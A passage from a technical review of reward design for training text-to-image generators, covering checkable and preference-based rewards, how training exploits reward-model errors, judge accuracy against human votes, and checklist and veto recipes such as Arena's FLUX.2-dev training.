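The text reward produced the largest gain on its own task and the smallest gains elsewhere. Accuracy on that task doubled from 0.476 to 0.962, while GenEval rose by only 0.009. GenEval 2, HPSv2.1, HPSv3, the Aesthetic score and UnifiedReward all fell slightly. ImageReward rose about a third as much as it did with VVR-Easy.

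So a checkable reward doesn't necessarily teach general skill. Variety is one plausible reason for the difference. The text prompts all ask for a sign, and spelling a word correctly has little to do with where a bench should go. The shape tasks mix numbers, positions, sizes and colours, which many other prompts also specify.

GenEval 2 worked better as a reward. Training with it nearly doubled the GenEval 2 score, raised GenEval by 0.072, and gave about the same ImageReward and HPSv3 gains as VVR-Easy. But the transfer was oddly one-sided, since training on GenEval 2 raised VVRBench accuracy only from 2.8% to 3.9%, although both involve counting and placing objects.

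### Mixing shapes with other rewards

Li and colleagues then mixed VVR-Easy with three existing sets of rewards. Each prompt kept its own scorer, and the total amount of training stayed the same, so shape prompts replaced some of the original ones. Shape prompts made up half of the first two mixtures and a sixth of the third, which also used GenEval, GenEval 2, text, PickScore and UnifiedReward. The table shows how much each score changed after the replacement.

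| Original reward | GenEval | GenEval 2 | Text accuracy | ImageReward | HPSv2.1 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval 2 | +0.030 | +0.025 | +0.030 | +0.045 | +0.005 | +0.222 |
| Text | +0.053 | +0.027 | −0.021 | +0.092 | 0.000 | +0.164 |
| Five rewards | +0.012 | +0.041 | −0.030 | +0.027 | +0.006 | +0.307 |

The GenEval 2 mixture did at least as well as GenEval 2 alone on all ten outside measures, including GenEval 2 itself, even though it used half as many GenEval 2 prompts. Several gains were tiny, but those on ImageReward and HPSv2.1 were clearly larger than chance would explain. The mixture also restored the shading on the vase, and its HPSv2.1 and Aesthetic scores ended slightly above the original model's. Training on real objects seems to have prevented the flat look while the shapes still improved accuracy.

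However, both other mixtures lost 2 or 3 points on text, presumably because they had fewer text prompts to learn from.

The annotators preferred the GenEval 2 mixture to GenEval 2 alone in 58.6% of comparisons outside the shape tasks, with an interval of 52.6% to 64.6%. On the DrawBench prompts, they preferred the mixture in 57.5% of comparisons, but with only 40 prompts the interval runs from 45% to 69%, so the extra benefit on open-ended prompts is unproven.

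### A run in which GenEval training did harm

The strongest opposing evidence comes from Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Space Right*. They used Flow-GRPO to train the same base model on GenEval and on GenEval 2, then tested the resulting models on three outside benchmarks. A large vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the pictures. The first three rows of the table are percentages.

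| Measure | Original model | GenEval reward | GenEval 2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D layout (UniGenBench++) | 82.9 | 43.6 | 84.2 |
| Spatial prompts (SpatialGenEval) | 65.0 | 48.1 | 68.4 |
| Average of seven outside scores | 78.4 | 51.9 | 81.2 |
| ImageReward | 0.740 | −1.317 | 0.241 |
| HPSv2 | 0.283 | 0.162 | 0.226 |

The GenEval column seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found that the 2D position score nearly doubled on T2I-CompBench++. The most likely explanation is that Tan and colleagues' run damaged image quality. Its ImageReward of −1.317 is far below even the 0.44 that Flow-GRPO's run without a KL penalty scored on DrawBench. A judge is unlikely to mark a bench as correctly placed on the left if the bench is unrecognisable. Tan and colleagues also show outside scores falling as training continues, so a shorter run or a stronger penalty might have kept the benefit. They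 had little reason to tune this reward, because they were promoting a rival one.

In their results for BAGEL, another openly available model, GenEval training with Flow-GRPO lowered the score on spatial prompts from 70.9 to 62.3 and the 2D layout score from 91.8 to 88.0. These drops are harder to dismiss because BAGEL's pictures hadn't collapsed; its ImageReward fell only from 0.753 to 0.666. BAGEL was already good at layout, so it had less to learn from the reward and more existing skill that training could damage.

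GenEval 2 training again carried over better on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where all seven outside scores rose. Pictures matched their prompts more closely both in this run and in Li and colleagues' run with the same reward. But the score from ImageReward, a preference model, fell by about 0.5 in this run, whereas it rose by 0.18 in theirs.

### The same skills by another route

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tested transfer from the opposite direction, training an image generator on ordinary users' prompts instead of on GenEval. They first trained a reward model on human choices between images, mixed with pictures that each came with one correct and one incorrect caption. An incorrect caption might give a count that is off by one, or say "left" where the correct one says "right". They then used this reward model to train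 the generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

Of the reward models Su and colleagues compared, their own led to the highest GenEval score. To check that this advantage wasn't specific to GenEval, they retested the trained generators on T2I-CompBench, an earlier version of the benchmark that Liu and colleagues used, with 300 prompts each for colour, position and counting. The generator trained with their reward model again had the best average. Its lead was largest in position and counting, while in colour it was about level with the strongest rivals.

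A control run shows that the caption pairs caused the GenEval gain. With a reward model trained only on the human choices, the generator's GenEval score fell from about 46% to 39% between the 10th and 50th rounds of training, while with the caption pairs it rose to 61.5%. The Aesthetic score was 6.42 in both runs, so better counting and placement didn't make the pictures more attractive by that measure.

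Position and counting improved on outside prompts after training with three different rewards: GenEval's detector, code that checks coloured shapes, and a model taught with right and wrong captions. Colour improved less. Attractiveness rose in some runs, stayed level in others and collapsed in one, depending on the other rewards used and probably on how much training changed the model. A designer could hope that such training would make the model draw four robbers in the car more often, but would have little reason to expect better dusk light or film grain.

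## Do rewards learned from human choices avoid the problem?

Rewards learned from human choices avoid the problem only in part. A preference reward responds to how good a picture looks, which an object detector ignores. But it is a learned estimate of what people would choose, and training can exploit its errors as readily as a detector's. In several experiments, the preference score kept rising while the pictures got worse.

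### What a preference score means

Most preference rewards rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning scores into probabilities of choice. If pictures $a$ and $b$ answer the same prompt and have scores $f_a$ and $f_b$, the model predicts that a person will prefer $a$ with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{f_a}}{e^{f_a}+e^{f_b}} = \sigma(f_a - f_b)$$

When two pictures have equal scores, the model predicts an even split in people's choices. It predicts that a picture with a lead of 1 will be chosen 73% of the time, and one with a lead of 2, 88% of the time. The loss given earlier for ImageReward is the negative logarithm of this probability, so fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's recorded choices as likely as possible. Xu and colleagues got up to 36 pairwise choices from each ranking of nine pictures.

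A reward model learned from human choices predicts which pictures people would prefer by comparing their scores, so adding 10 to every score would change none of its predictions. A high score therefore means only that the model expects people to choose this picture over others. The model learned to predict this from the pictures annotators saw, but a generator in training makes new ones. GRPO reinforces whichever new pictures score highest, including both pictures that people would like and pictures that the reward model overrates.

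Some rewards learned from human choices have known biases. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore favours purple images and ImageReward favours overexposed areas. Training on a learned reward can also make pictures less faithful to their prompts. When Ban, Xie and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone for 1,000 steps, the HPSv3 score rose by 33%, but the share of the prompts' requirements that the pictures met fell by about 14%. It fell even though the human choices used to train HPSv3 covered faithfulness to the prompt as well as looks.

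More data doesn't seem to prevent this. Ban, Hsu and colleagues fitted a reward model to about 5 million votes, and when they trained on it alone, its score also kept rising after real quality levelled off and began to fall.

### Why small differences can matter too much

*PREF-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Flux.1-dev on two preference rewards. With HPSv2, the reward rose steadily, but around step 160 the pictures became severely oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, the reward rose quickly and the pictures drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

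Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the last step in GRPO's arithmetic, which divides each picture's distance from the group's average score by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four pictures score 0.3457, 0.3530, 0.3496 and 0.3494. The mean is 0.3494 and the standard deviation is 0.0026, so the advantages are about −1.44, 1.38, 0.07 and −0.01. Training pushes hard towards the second picture and away from the first, although their scores differ by only 0.0073. The advantages would be the same if the scores were a hundred times further apart. Wang and colleagues call this exaggeration of small differences "illusory advantage".

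The division matters because scores contain errors. A picture's score can be written as $R_i = q_i + e_i$, where $q_i$ is what people would think of it and $e_i$ is the reward model's error. When the pictures in a group are nearly equal in quality, most of the spread in their scores comes from $e$. Such a group would barely change the generator without the division, but dividing makes the squared advantages average 1 in every group, so a group whose scores differ mainly because of errors changes the generator about as much as one with real differences in quality.

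A small gap may still matter, though. In Zheng and colleagues' rescoring of Flow-GRPO, PickScore training raised HPSv2.1 by only 0.037, and a gap of 0.0073 would be a fifth of that. Whether the gap matters depends on its size relative to the reward model's error, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

Amplification alone also cannot make pictures dark. Random errors might raise the score of a dark picture in one group and a bright one in the next, and they largely cancel over thousands of groups. A steady drift requires a consistent error, such as slightly higher scores for darker pictures. The division then gives that slight bias full weight whenever the pictures are otherwise alike.

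### Rankings in place of scores

The remedy, Pref-GRPO, uses a reward model that compares two pictures at a time. It compares every pair in the group, and a picture's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}\{x_i \succ x_j\}$$

where $G$ is the number of pictures and $\mathbf{1}\{x_i \succ x_j\}$ is 1 if picture $i$ beats picture $j$ and 0 otherwise. With eight pictures this takes 28 comparisons, which lengthened the scoring in each training step from 3 seconds to 7. GRPO then converts the win rates into advantages as before, including the division by their spread. Here is the effect on the four pictures above, if the comparisons follow the order of the scores:

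| Score | Advantage from score | Win rate | Advantage from win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3530 | 1.38 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| 0.3496 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 0.3494 | −0.01 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| 0.3457 | −1.44 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

The two extreme advantages shrink slightly, but the gap between the middle two pictures, whose scores differ by 0.0002, grows from 0.08 to 0.89. Ranking can still magnify trivial differences, but it limits how large an advantage can get. In a group of eight without ties, the top picture always gets 1.53, whereas a single outlier among raw scores can reach 2.65. A picture that is far darker than the rest therefore gets no more than one that is slightly darker, which weakens the incentive to produce extreme pictures.

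Ranking also averages out random mistakes, because each picture's reward is based on seven comparisons. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, the trained model lost only 1.5 points on their main benchmark. That result provides little evidence about the effect of a bias that all the comparisons share. If the judge always picks the darker of two otherwise equal pictures, the darkest of the eight wins all seven of its comparisons and gets the largest possible advantage.

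Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on GenEval, T2I-CompBench and their own UniGenBench. UniGenBench has 600 prompts covering 27 kinds of requirement, including colours, facial expressions and logical reasoning, and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to score the images.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Flux.1-dev) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 48.17 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
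| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 59.31 | 46.77 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward, scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 50.20 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward, scores turned into win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | – | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 51.85 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO is ahead in every column. It beats ordinary UnifiedReward training by 5.84 points on UniGenBench, whose prompts come from the same pipeline as the training prompts, and by 3.25 and 1.65 points on the other two benchmarks. Some skills barely improved. Its score on GenEval's position task rose from 18.5 to 26.0, far below the 99 that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached after training on GenEval's own rule.

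The fourth row is a control that separates the effect of ranking images from the effect of changing the judge. Pref-GRPO changed both, since its pairwise comparisons come from a different model, UnifiedReward-Think. The control only converts the ordinary UnifiedReward scores into win rates. It gained 0.70 points on UniGenBench, 12% of Pref-GRPO's 5.84-point gain, and 0.85 points on GenEval, 26% of Pref-GRPO's 3.25-point gain. Most of the measured improvement therefore came from the new judge.

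Wang and colleagues nevertheless call relative comparison "the key stabilizing factor", because the control's pictures were much less dark than those from ordinary training. This is reasonable evidence that ranking slows the drift, but it comes from example pictures. The judge also ranks pictures the same way in both runs, so a longer run might still produce dark pictures.

### Circular evaluation

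Training on HPSv2 lowered scores on all three content benchmarks and, according to Wang and colleagues, oversaturated the images. But PickScore, ImageReward and the Aesthetic score all rose, so a paper that reported only those three would have concluded that the training succeeded.

This is circular evaluation: testing a model trained on one preference reward with other preference models that may share its errors. Suppose a picture's score from preference model $k$ is

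$$s_k = q + c + e_k$$

where $q$ is what people would think of it, $c$ is an error that the preference models have in common, and $e_k$ is an error peculiar to model $k$. Training on $s_1$ can raise any of its three parts. Testing with $s_2$ leaves out gains in $e_1$, which makes it a better test than $s_1$, but it still counts gains in $c$. Only people's judgments leave out both.

$c$ is probably sizeable. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) points out that HPSv2.0, HPSv2.1 and PickScore all started from the same CLIP model. ImageReward builds on a different network, BLIP, so it should be somewhat more independent. The models' differing colour biases also suggest that their errors overlap only partly. But Shen and colleagues cite earlier findings that these models all give higher scores to smooth pictures with little detail, and Hong and colleagues found that several of them often fail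 to penalise malformed objects.

The practice is common. For instance, *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) measures preference with PickScore, HPSv3 and ImageReward. It gives a fair reason for choosing them over older measures, which is that CLIPScore can miss poor realism and aesthetic predictors don't take the prompt into account. The three are better tests for that reason, but they are not independent.

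Shen and colleagues' experiment shows how far such scores can differ from people's judgments. They compared five ways of training Flux.1-dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward model. ReFL (the gradient method from ImageReward), DRaFT-LV and Direct-Align pass gradients back from the reward model, while DanceGRPO is a version of GRPO. The fifth, SRPO, is their own method. Trained annotators and experts then graded images for 500 prompts on a four-level scale, and the last two columns give the percentage rated "excellent", the top grade.

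| Training | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | Excellent for realism | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Flux.1-dev) | 0.289 | 22.67 | 1.115 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 22.98 | 1.195 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 22.93 | 1.178 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 22.80 | 1.218 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 23.03 | 1.223 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 23.04 | 1.118 | 38.9 | 29.4 |

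The first four methods raised all three preference scores, but all four earned fewer top grades overall than the untrained model. The drops are small, and a count of top grades can't show whether mediocre pictures became good ones. Still, those two columns show no sign of the improvement that the scores imply. By contrast, SRPO's HPSv2.1 and ImageReward scores are about the same as the untrained model's, yet people gave it the top grade more than five times as often. Its PickScore did rise, but by almost exactly as much as that of Direct-Align, which people liked less than the untrained model.

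SRPO builds on Direct-Align and uses the same reward model, so the difference between them lies mostly in how the reward enters training. It scores each picture twice, once with wanted words such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with unwanted ones, and rewards the difference. If HPSv2.1 adds a bonus $b$ for reddish pictures whatever the prompt, the bonus cancels:

$$(s_{\text{wanted}} + b) - (s_{\text{unwanted}} + b) = s_{\text{wanted}} - s_{\text{unwanted}}$$

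Pref-GRPO's comparisons between different pictures can't do this, because one picture may be redder than the other. SRPO's large lead should be discounted somewhat, because the method trained towards realism and fine detail and the annotators graded both. SRPO also depends on words that appear often in the reward model's training data. It produced grid-like flaws for the cyberpunk style, which is rare in HPSv2's training data.

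The same doubt applies to Flow-GRPO's PickScore run. The run also improved on ImageReward, but this is weaker evidence than human votes would be, and the ImageReward score did not reflect the run's loss of variety either.

### How often preference models agree with people

The most demanding recent test is *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025). Its text-to-image section has 1,000 pairs of pictures from generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, GPT-Image-1 and Imagen 4. Nine general-purpose AI models first judged each pair in both orders, and Hu and colleagues discarded the pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair, and the team dropped those with wide disagreement or no clear winner. A judge's accuracy is how often it picks the picture most annotators preferred, and guessing gives about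 50%.

| Judge | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Image-text match | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | Preference model | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | Preference model | 54.7% |
| PickScore | Preference model | 58.6% |
| UnifiedReward | Preference model | 59.8% |
| HPSv3 | Preference model | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | General-purpose | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | General-purpose | 70.5% |
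| Gemini 3 Pro | General-purpose | 74.4% |

ImageReward, one of the most widely used measures in this literature, scores 54%, where guessing would score 50%. It scored 65% on its own test set in 2023. Hu and colleagues suggest that several preference models do poorly on images from newer generators because they were trained on images from much older ones. Part of the drop must also come from the test's lack of easy pairs, so these models probably do better on ordinary comparisons.

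People agreed with each other on 95% of the final pairs, but that figure is inflated because the team had removed the pairs that divided them. Agreement was lower among ImageReward's annotators and in Li and colleagues' study of shape training, where Fleiss' kappa was only 0.49 when ties counted as an answer (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The highest agreement with people that a judge could realistically reach on unfiltered pairs is therefore well below 95%.

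A measure that is often wrong on single pairs can still be useful for comparing generators, because random errors average out over many prompts. Xu and colleagues found that ImageReward's average scores ranked six generators from 2022 and 2023 in the same order as people did. But consistent errors don't average out, and training on a preference reward tends to enlarge them.

Judges are also worse at the comparisons that training requires. GRPO compares pictures that one generator made for the same prompt. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from different generators but on 70.4% of pairs from the same generator. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 71.0% and 59.1%.

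Smaller models are becoming better judges. *RationalRewards* (2026) describes a reasoning reward model with 8 billion parameters that beats every open preference model that returns only a score, and comes close to GPT-5 on the same benchmark. Asking a judge a narrower question can also help. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.4% on Hu and colleagues' pairs, no better than guessing, but reached 80% in Hong and colleagues' test when a tuned prompt asked it only about visible flaws.

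Judges that are more accurate on this benchmark are also better at choosing among finished pictures. Hu and colleagues had seven judges each pick the best of eight candidates, and the judges' accuracy correlated with the quality of their picks at above 0.8. When GPT-5 chose, a Flux model's score on another benchmark, GenAI-Bench, rose from 73% to 79%. But a judge's errors can do little harm when it only chooses among eight finished pictures. Over thousands of training steps, a generator can learn to make pictures that the judge overrates and that it would almost never have produced before that training.

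## Which training changes raise human preference?

The best evidence from ordinary users supports combining a preference reward with checklists and safeguards against known exploits. Ban, Hsu and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev this way, and its score in the Arena leaderboard's blind votes rose by 69 points, which corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons with the original model. In AI-judged tests, training on the checklist alone made the same model clearly worse, and training on a preference reward alone left it the same or worse. Most other remedies keep the trained model closer to the original, and the evidence for them mainly shows that they reduce the damage from training.

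### Three scores for each picture

The training used 10,000 prompts that people had typed on Arena. A language model first removed requests to edit an existing picture and prompts that were very short, in other languages or dependent on obscure names. This filtering seems to matter, since an early run on 100,000 unfiltered prompts did 3.6 points worse.

The first score is a preference reward. To build it, Ban and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model with about five million Arena votes on pictures from more than 100 generators. They repeated the main experiments with PickScore, which is public, so the results don't depend entirely on private data.

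The second score uses a checklist to measure how closely the picture follows the prompt. Before training, a Gemini model broke each prompt into yes/no questions, 18 on average. For the film poster, the questions might be whether there are robbers, whether there are four, and whether they are in a car. If the picture has no robbers, the other two questions fail automatically. A vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, answers the questions, and the score is the share answered yes.

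A checklist like this rewards only what is present, so a model can raise its score by adding objects that make a requirement easier to recognise. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A model trained on preference and faithfulness also put a solid wooden horse on the table. The third score, for constraints, therefore covers unwanted additions, such as scenery behind a logo that should have no background.

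Penalising additions makes no sense when a prompt leaves room for invention, so a classifier labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open. The constraint score counts only for strict prompts, which make up about 31% of the training set. "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" is open. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts and agreed with the classifier 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict.

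### Adding the scores and vetoing exploits

If preference scores typically vary by 2 points and faithfulness scores by 0.1, faithfulness will barely affect their sum. Ban and colleagues therefore convert each raw score $r$ separately to

$$z = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the whole batch of pictures in a training step. They add the three results with equal weight, then compare each picture's total with the average for its prompt.

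The last step also divides by the spread of the whole batch. A group of nearly identical pictures therefore gets only small advantages, which avoids the "illusory advantage" of ordinary GRPO.

After a first round of training, Ban and colleagues examined 205 of the model's failures and found two recurring exploits. The model added unrequested garbled text, and it drifted towards photorealism even when the prompt named another style. They wrote a detector question for each. Garbled text is visible in a single picture, but excessive photorealism is a matter of degree, so the judge checks for it by comparing the picture with one that the original model made from the same prompt. A second check turns a detector off when the supposed flaw wouldn't conflict with the prompt, such as photorealism in a requested photograph.

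The detectors act only as vetoes on the preference score:

$$\bar z_{\text{pref}} = z_{\text{pref}} - v\,\max(z_{\text{pref}},\,0)$$

Here $v$ is 1 if any applicable detector finds the flaw it checks for and 0 otherwise. If a poster has garbled lettering, a preference score of 1.2 drops to 0, but a score of −0.8 stays the same.

A clean picture gets no bonus, because a bonus would let the model get reward by avoiding text altogether, even on a poster that needs a title. The veto still leaves some of this incentive, since vetoing one picture raises the relative standing of the others in its group. But the veto can only cancel reward that the flawed picture would have received from the preference model.

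The final step needs no more training. Each run leaves the original network frozen and learns a set of adjustments to its weights. Ban and colleagues average the adjustments from a run without detectors and a run with them:

$$\Delta W = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta W_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta W_2$$

The two runs often lost to the original model on different prompts. Of 1,000 validation prompts, the first run clearly lost on 204 and the second on 234, but only 92 of those prompts were the same.

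### Results from AI judges

Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 compared each trained model's pictures with those from the original FLUX.2-dev on the validation prompts. They judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as half a win. A win rate of 0.5 is an even split. "Arena" in the table means the preference reward fitted to Arena votes.

| Training | Gemini, Arena | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
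|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | 0.366 | – | 0.367 | – |
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.461 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.537 |
| The same, with constraints | 0.642 | 0.581 | 0.561 | 0.611 |
| The same, with constraints and vetoes | 0.635 | 0.571 | 0.567 | 0.585 |
| Average of the last two models | 0.660 | 0.626 | 0.572 | 0.623 |

The faithfulness runs used no preference reward, so they have one figure per judge. The 95% intervals extend 0.02 to 0.03 on either side of each figure. For the final model, the interval is 0.549 to 0.595 for the lowest figure and 0.635 to 0.683 for the highest.

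Training only for faithfulness washed out detail and dropped requested styles. Training against GenEval's detector had a similar effect, although the checklist covers far more of the prompt. Training only for preference added generic decoration and neglected requested content. The model trained on both rewards beat the original under both judges, so each reward evidently limits the damage from the other.

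The benefit of constraints is less certain. With the Arena reward, they added 5.3 points under Gemini but 0.4 under GPT-5.4. With PickScore, they added 0.4 points under Gemini and 7.4 under GPT-5.4. The paper's text reports gains of 7.1 and 4.9 points from constraints under Gemini, but its table doesn't support those figures.

Ban and colleagues also tested the multi-reward recipe that Zheng and colleagues released with DiffusionNFT. It did worst under Gemini, with a win rate of 0.290 (0.266–0.315), and reached 0.396 (0.370–0.421) under GPT-5.4. The recipe includes rule-based GenEval and text rewards, but it also uses HPSv2 and CLIPScore, which the other runs don't. With no matching run without the rule-based rewards, these results can't show whether those rewards lower human preference.

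The order of training makes that explanation even weaker. The recipe has five stages of 30 steps each. Stages 1, 3 and 5 use only PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, stage 2 adds GenEval, and stage 4 adds text. Ban and colleagues report the best of five checkpoints, the first of which is at step 30, the end of stage 1. The step-30 checkpoint therefore can't have scored above 0.290 under Gemini either, although the model had not yet trained on GenEval or text rewards.

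### Which parts of the recipe matter

The next table shows how the win rate changed when Ban and colleagues switched from a simpler design to the one they chose.

| Change | Gemini, Arena | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints on all prompts → strict prompts only | 0.605 → 0.642 | 0.520 → 0.581 | 0.556 → 0.562 | 0.499 → 0.611 |
| Detectors on all prompts → where applicable | 0.559 → 0.635 | 0.570 → 0.571 | 0.500 → 0.567 | 0.552 → 0.585 |
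| Detector score added → veto | 0.526 → 0.635 | 0.419 → 0.571 | 0.473 → 0.567 | 0.411 → 0.585 |
| Averaging within one run → across two runs | 0.644 → 0.660 | 0.561 → 0.626 | 0.547 → 0.572 | 0.568 → 0.623 |

The veto made the biggest difference. When the detectors' answers counted as an ordinary fourth reward instead, three of the four win rates fell below 50%. So a detector for a real flaw can still do harm if the model earns reward for passing it. This doesn't always happen, since ArtifactReward helped as an added reward in Hong and colleagues' smaller models.

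However, the veto run did no better overall than the run with no detectors. It won more often on faithfulness and clean text but less often on composition. The gain came from averaging the two runs. Averaging two checkpoints of the same run helped less, which suggests that using different rewards helped beyond the smoothing effect of averaging.

Fitting the preference model to more votes raised the win rate, but with sharply diminishing returns. Under Gemini, the win rate was 0.537 with 10,000 votes, 0.607 with 100,000, 0.611 with 500,000, and 0.642 with the full set. GPT-5.4 preferred the final PickScore model to the one based on millions of Arena votes. With PickScore and a public set of 1,000 training prompts, the full recipe still reached 0.615 under Gemini and 0.604 under GPT-5.4, so other teams can test much of the recipe.

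The results also held up on 791 prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2, which played no part in training or choosing checkpoints. The final model won 60.1% of comparisons judged by Gemini, against 52.7% for preference training alone and 33.6% for faithfulness training alone.

### Votes from people

Ban and colleagues then entered trained models on Arena against many other models. The leaderboard summarises users' votes as Elo scores. A lead of $d$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of

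$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. For $d = 69$, the power of ten is 0.67, so $P$ is 1/1.67, or about 60%.

| Model | Original | Trained | Difference | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1132.8 ± 14 | 1202.1 ± 13 | 69 ± 19 | 60% (57–62%) |
| Ideogram 4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1223.5 ± 13 | 20 ± 14 | 53% (51–55%) |

The ranges in the last two columns assume that the paper's margins are 95% intervals and that their errors are independent. FLUX.2-dev's gain is well beyond what chance would explain. Ideogram 4's gain is small and only just beyond what chance would explain, but it put the model ahead of every open model on the leaderboard as of September 4, 2026.

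The human result for FLUX.2-dev falls within the AI judges' range of 0.57 to 0.66, which makes the AI-judged comparisons more credible. The later refinements have less support. The model without vetoes or averaging had already scored 1190.3, which accounts for 83% of the total gain, and the remaining 12 points are smaller than the margin of error on the final score.

Ideogram 4 had a better starting point, and training could easily damage it. Preference training alone gave win rates of only 0.27 to 0.40 under the AI judges. The model's lettering also tended to get worse during training, so all its runs included a text reward. A vision-language model transcribed the text in each picture without seeing the prompt, and software compared the transcript with the requested words. Prompts that asked for no text were exempt. When constraints were added too, win rates rose to between 0.53 and 0.62.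 A checkable reward can evidently be part of a training recipe that people like when it protects one skill and other rewards cover the rest, much as shape tasks worked best in a mixture.

These results come from one training run per setting, so a different random seed might change the order of close variants. Ban and colleagues also chose the best of five checkpoints on the same prompts they used to report win rates. If all five were equally good, picking the luckiest would raise the win rate by at most about 1.5 points. That is too little to explain a win rate of 0.66, but it makes differences of 1 or 2 points unreliable.

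The study also has a conflict of interest, because Arena, the company behind it, runs the leaderboard. Arena's users supplied the training prompts, the votes behind the Arena reward and the final test. Blind voting limits favouritism, but it can't show whether the models also suit people who don't use the site. The PickScore runs and the outside prompts partly address this concern, though AI models judged both.

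### Other checklist rewards

*RubricRL* uses a checklist as the entire reward. For each prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini writes ten criteria, which can cover realism and aesthetics as well as objects and text. It then scores each picture 0 or 1 on every criterion, and the reward is the average. Training with this reward raised the GenEval score of a generator built on the language model Phi-3 from 0.762 to 0.847, compared with 0.804 for HPSv2 and 0.809 for the best rival reward.

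The GenEval gain is notable because the training didn't use GenEval's detector. Attribute binding improved most, from 0.585 to 0.765, followed by counting, from 0.456 to 0.613. But the GenEval scores are weak evidence about preference, because in Ban and colleagues' faithfulness run the model learned to satisfy a checklist and still lost to the original.

Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, learn one list of criteria for all prompts from only 256 human choices. A vision-language model looks at each pair, explains why people preferred one picture, and turns the explanation into general rules. It then scores every picture on every rule. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the difference between the preferred and the rejected picture of pair $i$ on rule $j$. The weights $w_j$ minimise

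$$\lambda\sum_j |w_j| \;-\; \sum_i \log \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j\,\Delta_{ij}\Big)$$

The first term pushes the weights of redundant rules to zero, and the second rewards weights that predict people's choices. The system keeps the most useful rules with positive weights, looks for pairs they still rank wrongly, and writes new rules to cover them.

With these rules, the small judge Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with people on 62.5% of pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3, which had far more training data. Kao and colleagues then used the rules to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO. This raised the model's score on the short prompts of UniGenBench++ from 61.0 to 62.7, whereas training on HPSv3 lowered it to 58.8.

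In a small human test of AutoRubric-T2I, 30 people saw pictures for 20 prompts and chose the best of four. One picture came from the original model, and the other three came from models trained with an ordinary preference reward, an earlier rule-learning method and AutoRubric-T2I. People chose the AutoRubric-T2I picture 44.8% of the time, where chance would give 25%. This is encouraging, but a share of a four-way choice isn't a win rate against the original model. The stated interval of 40.7% to 48.9% also looks too narrow, because it is about what 600 independent choices would give, but these choices came from only 20 prompts.

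### Holding the model near real or original pictures

Other researchers keep the reward and change the penalty for moving away from the original model. In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual KL penalty fails when it is most needed. The penalty compares the trained and original networks on pictures that the trained model is making. As those pictures become less like the images the original network learned from, the comparison stops being meaningful. In one video run with a strong penalty, the measured distance stayed stable while noisy textures spread across the videos.

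Their method, DDRL, uses a fixed collection of images instead. While training on the reward, the model also continues to train on its original task of removing noise from these images, which can be real or generated by the original model. If it gets worse at making ordinary pictures, its error on this task rises.

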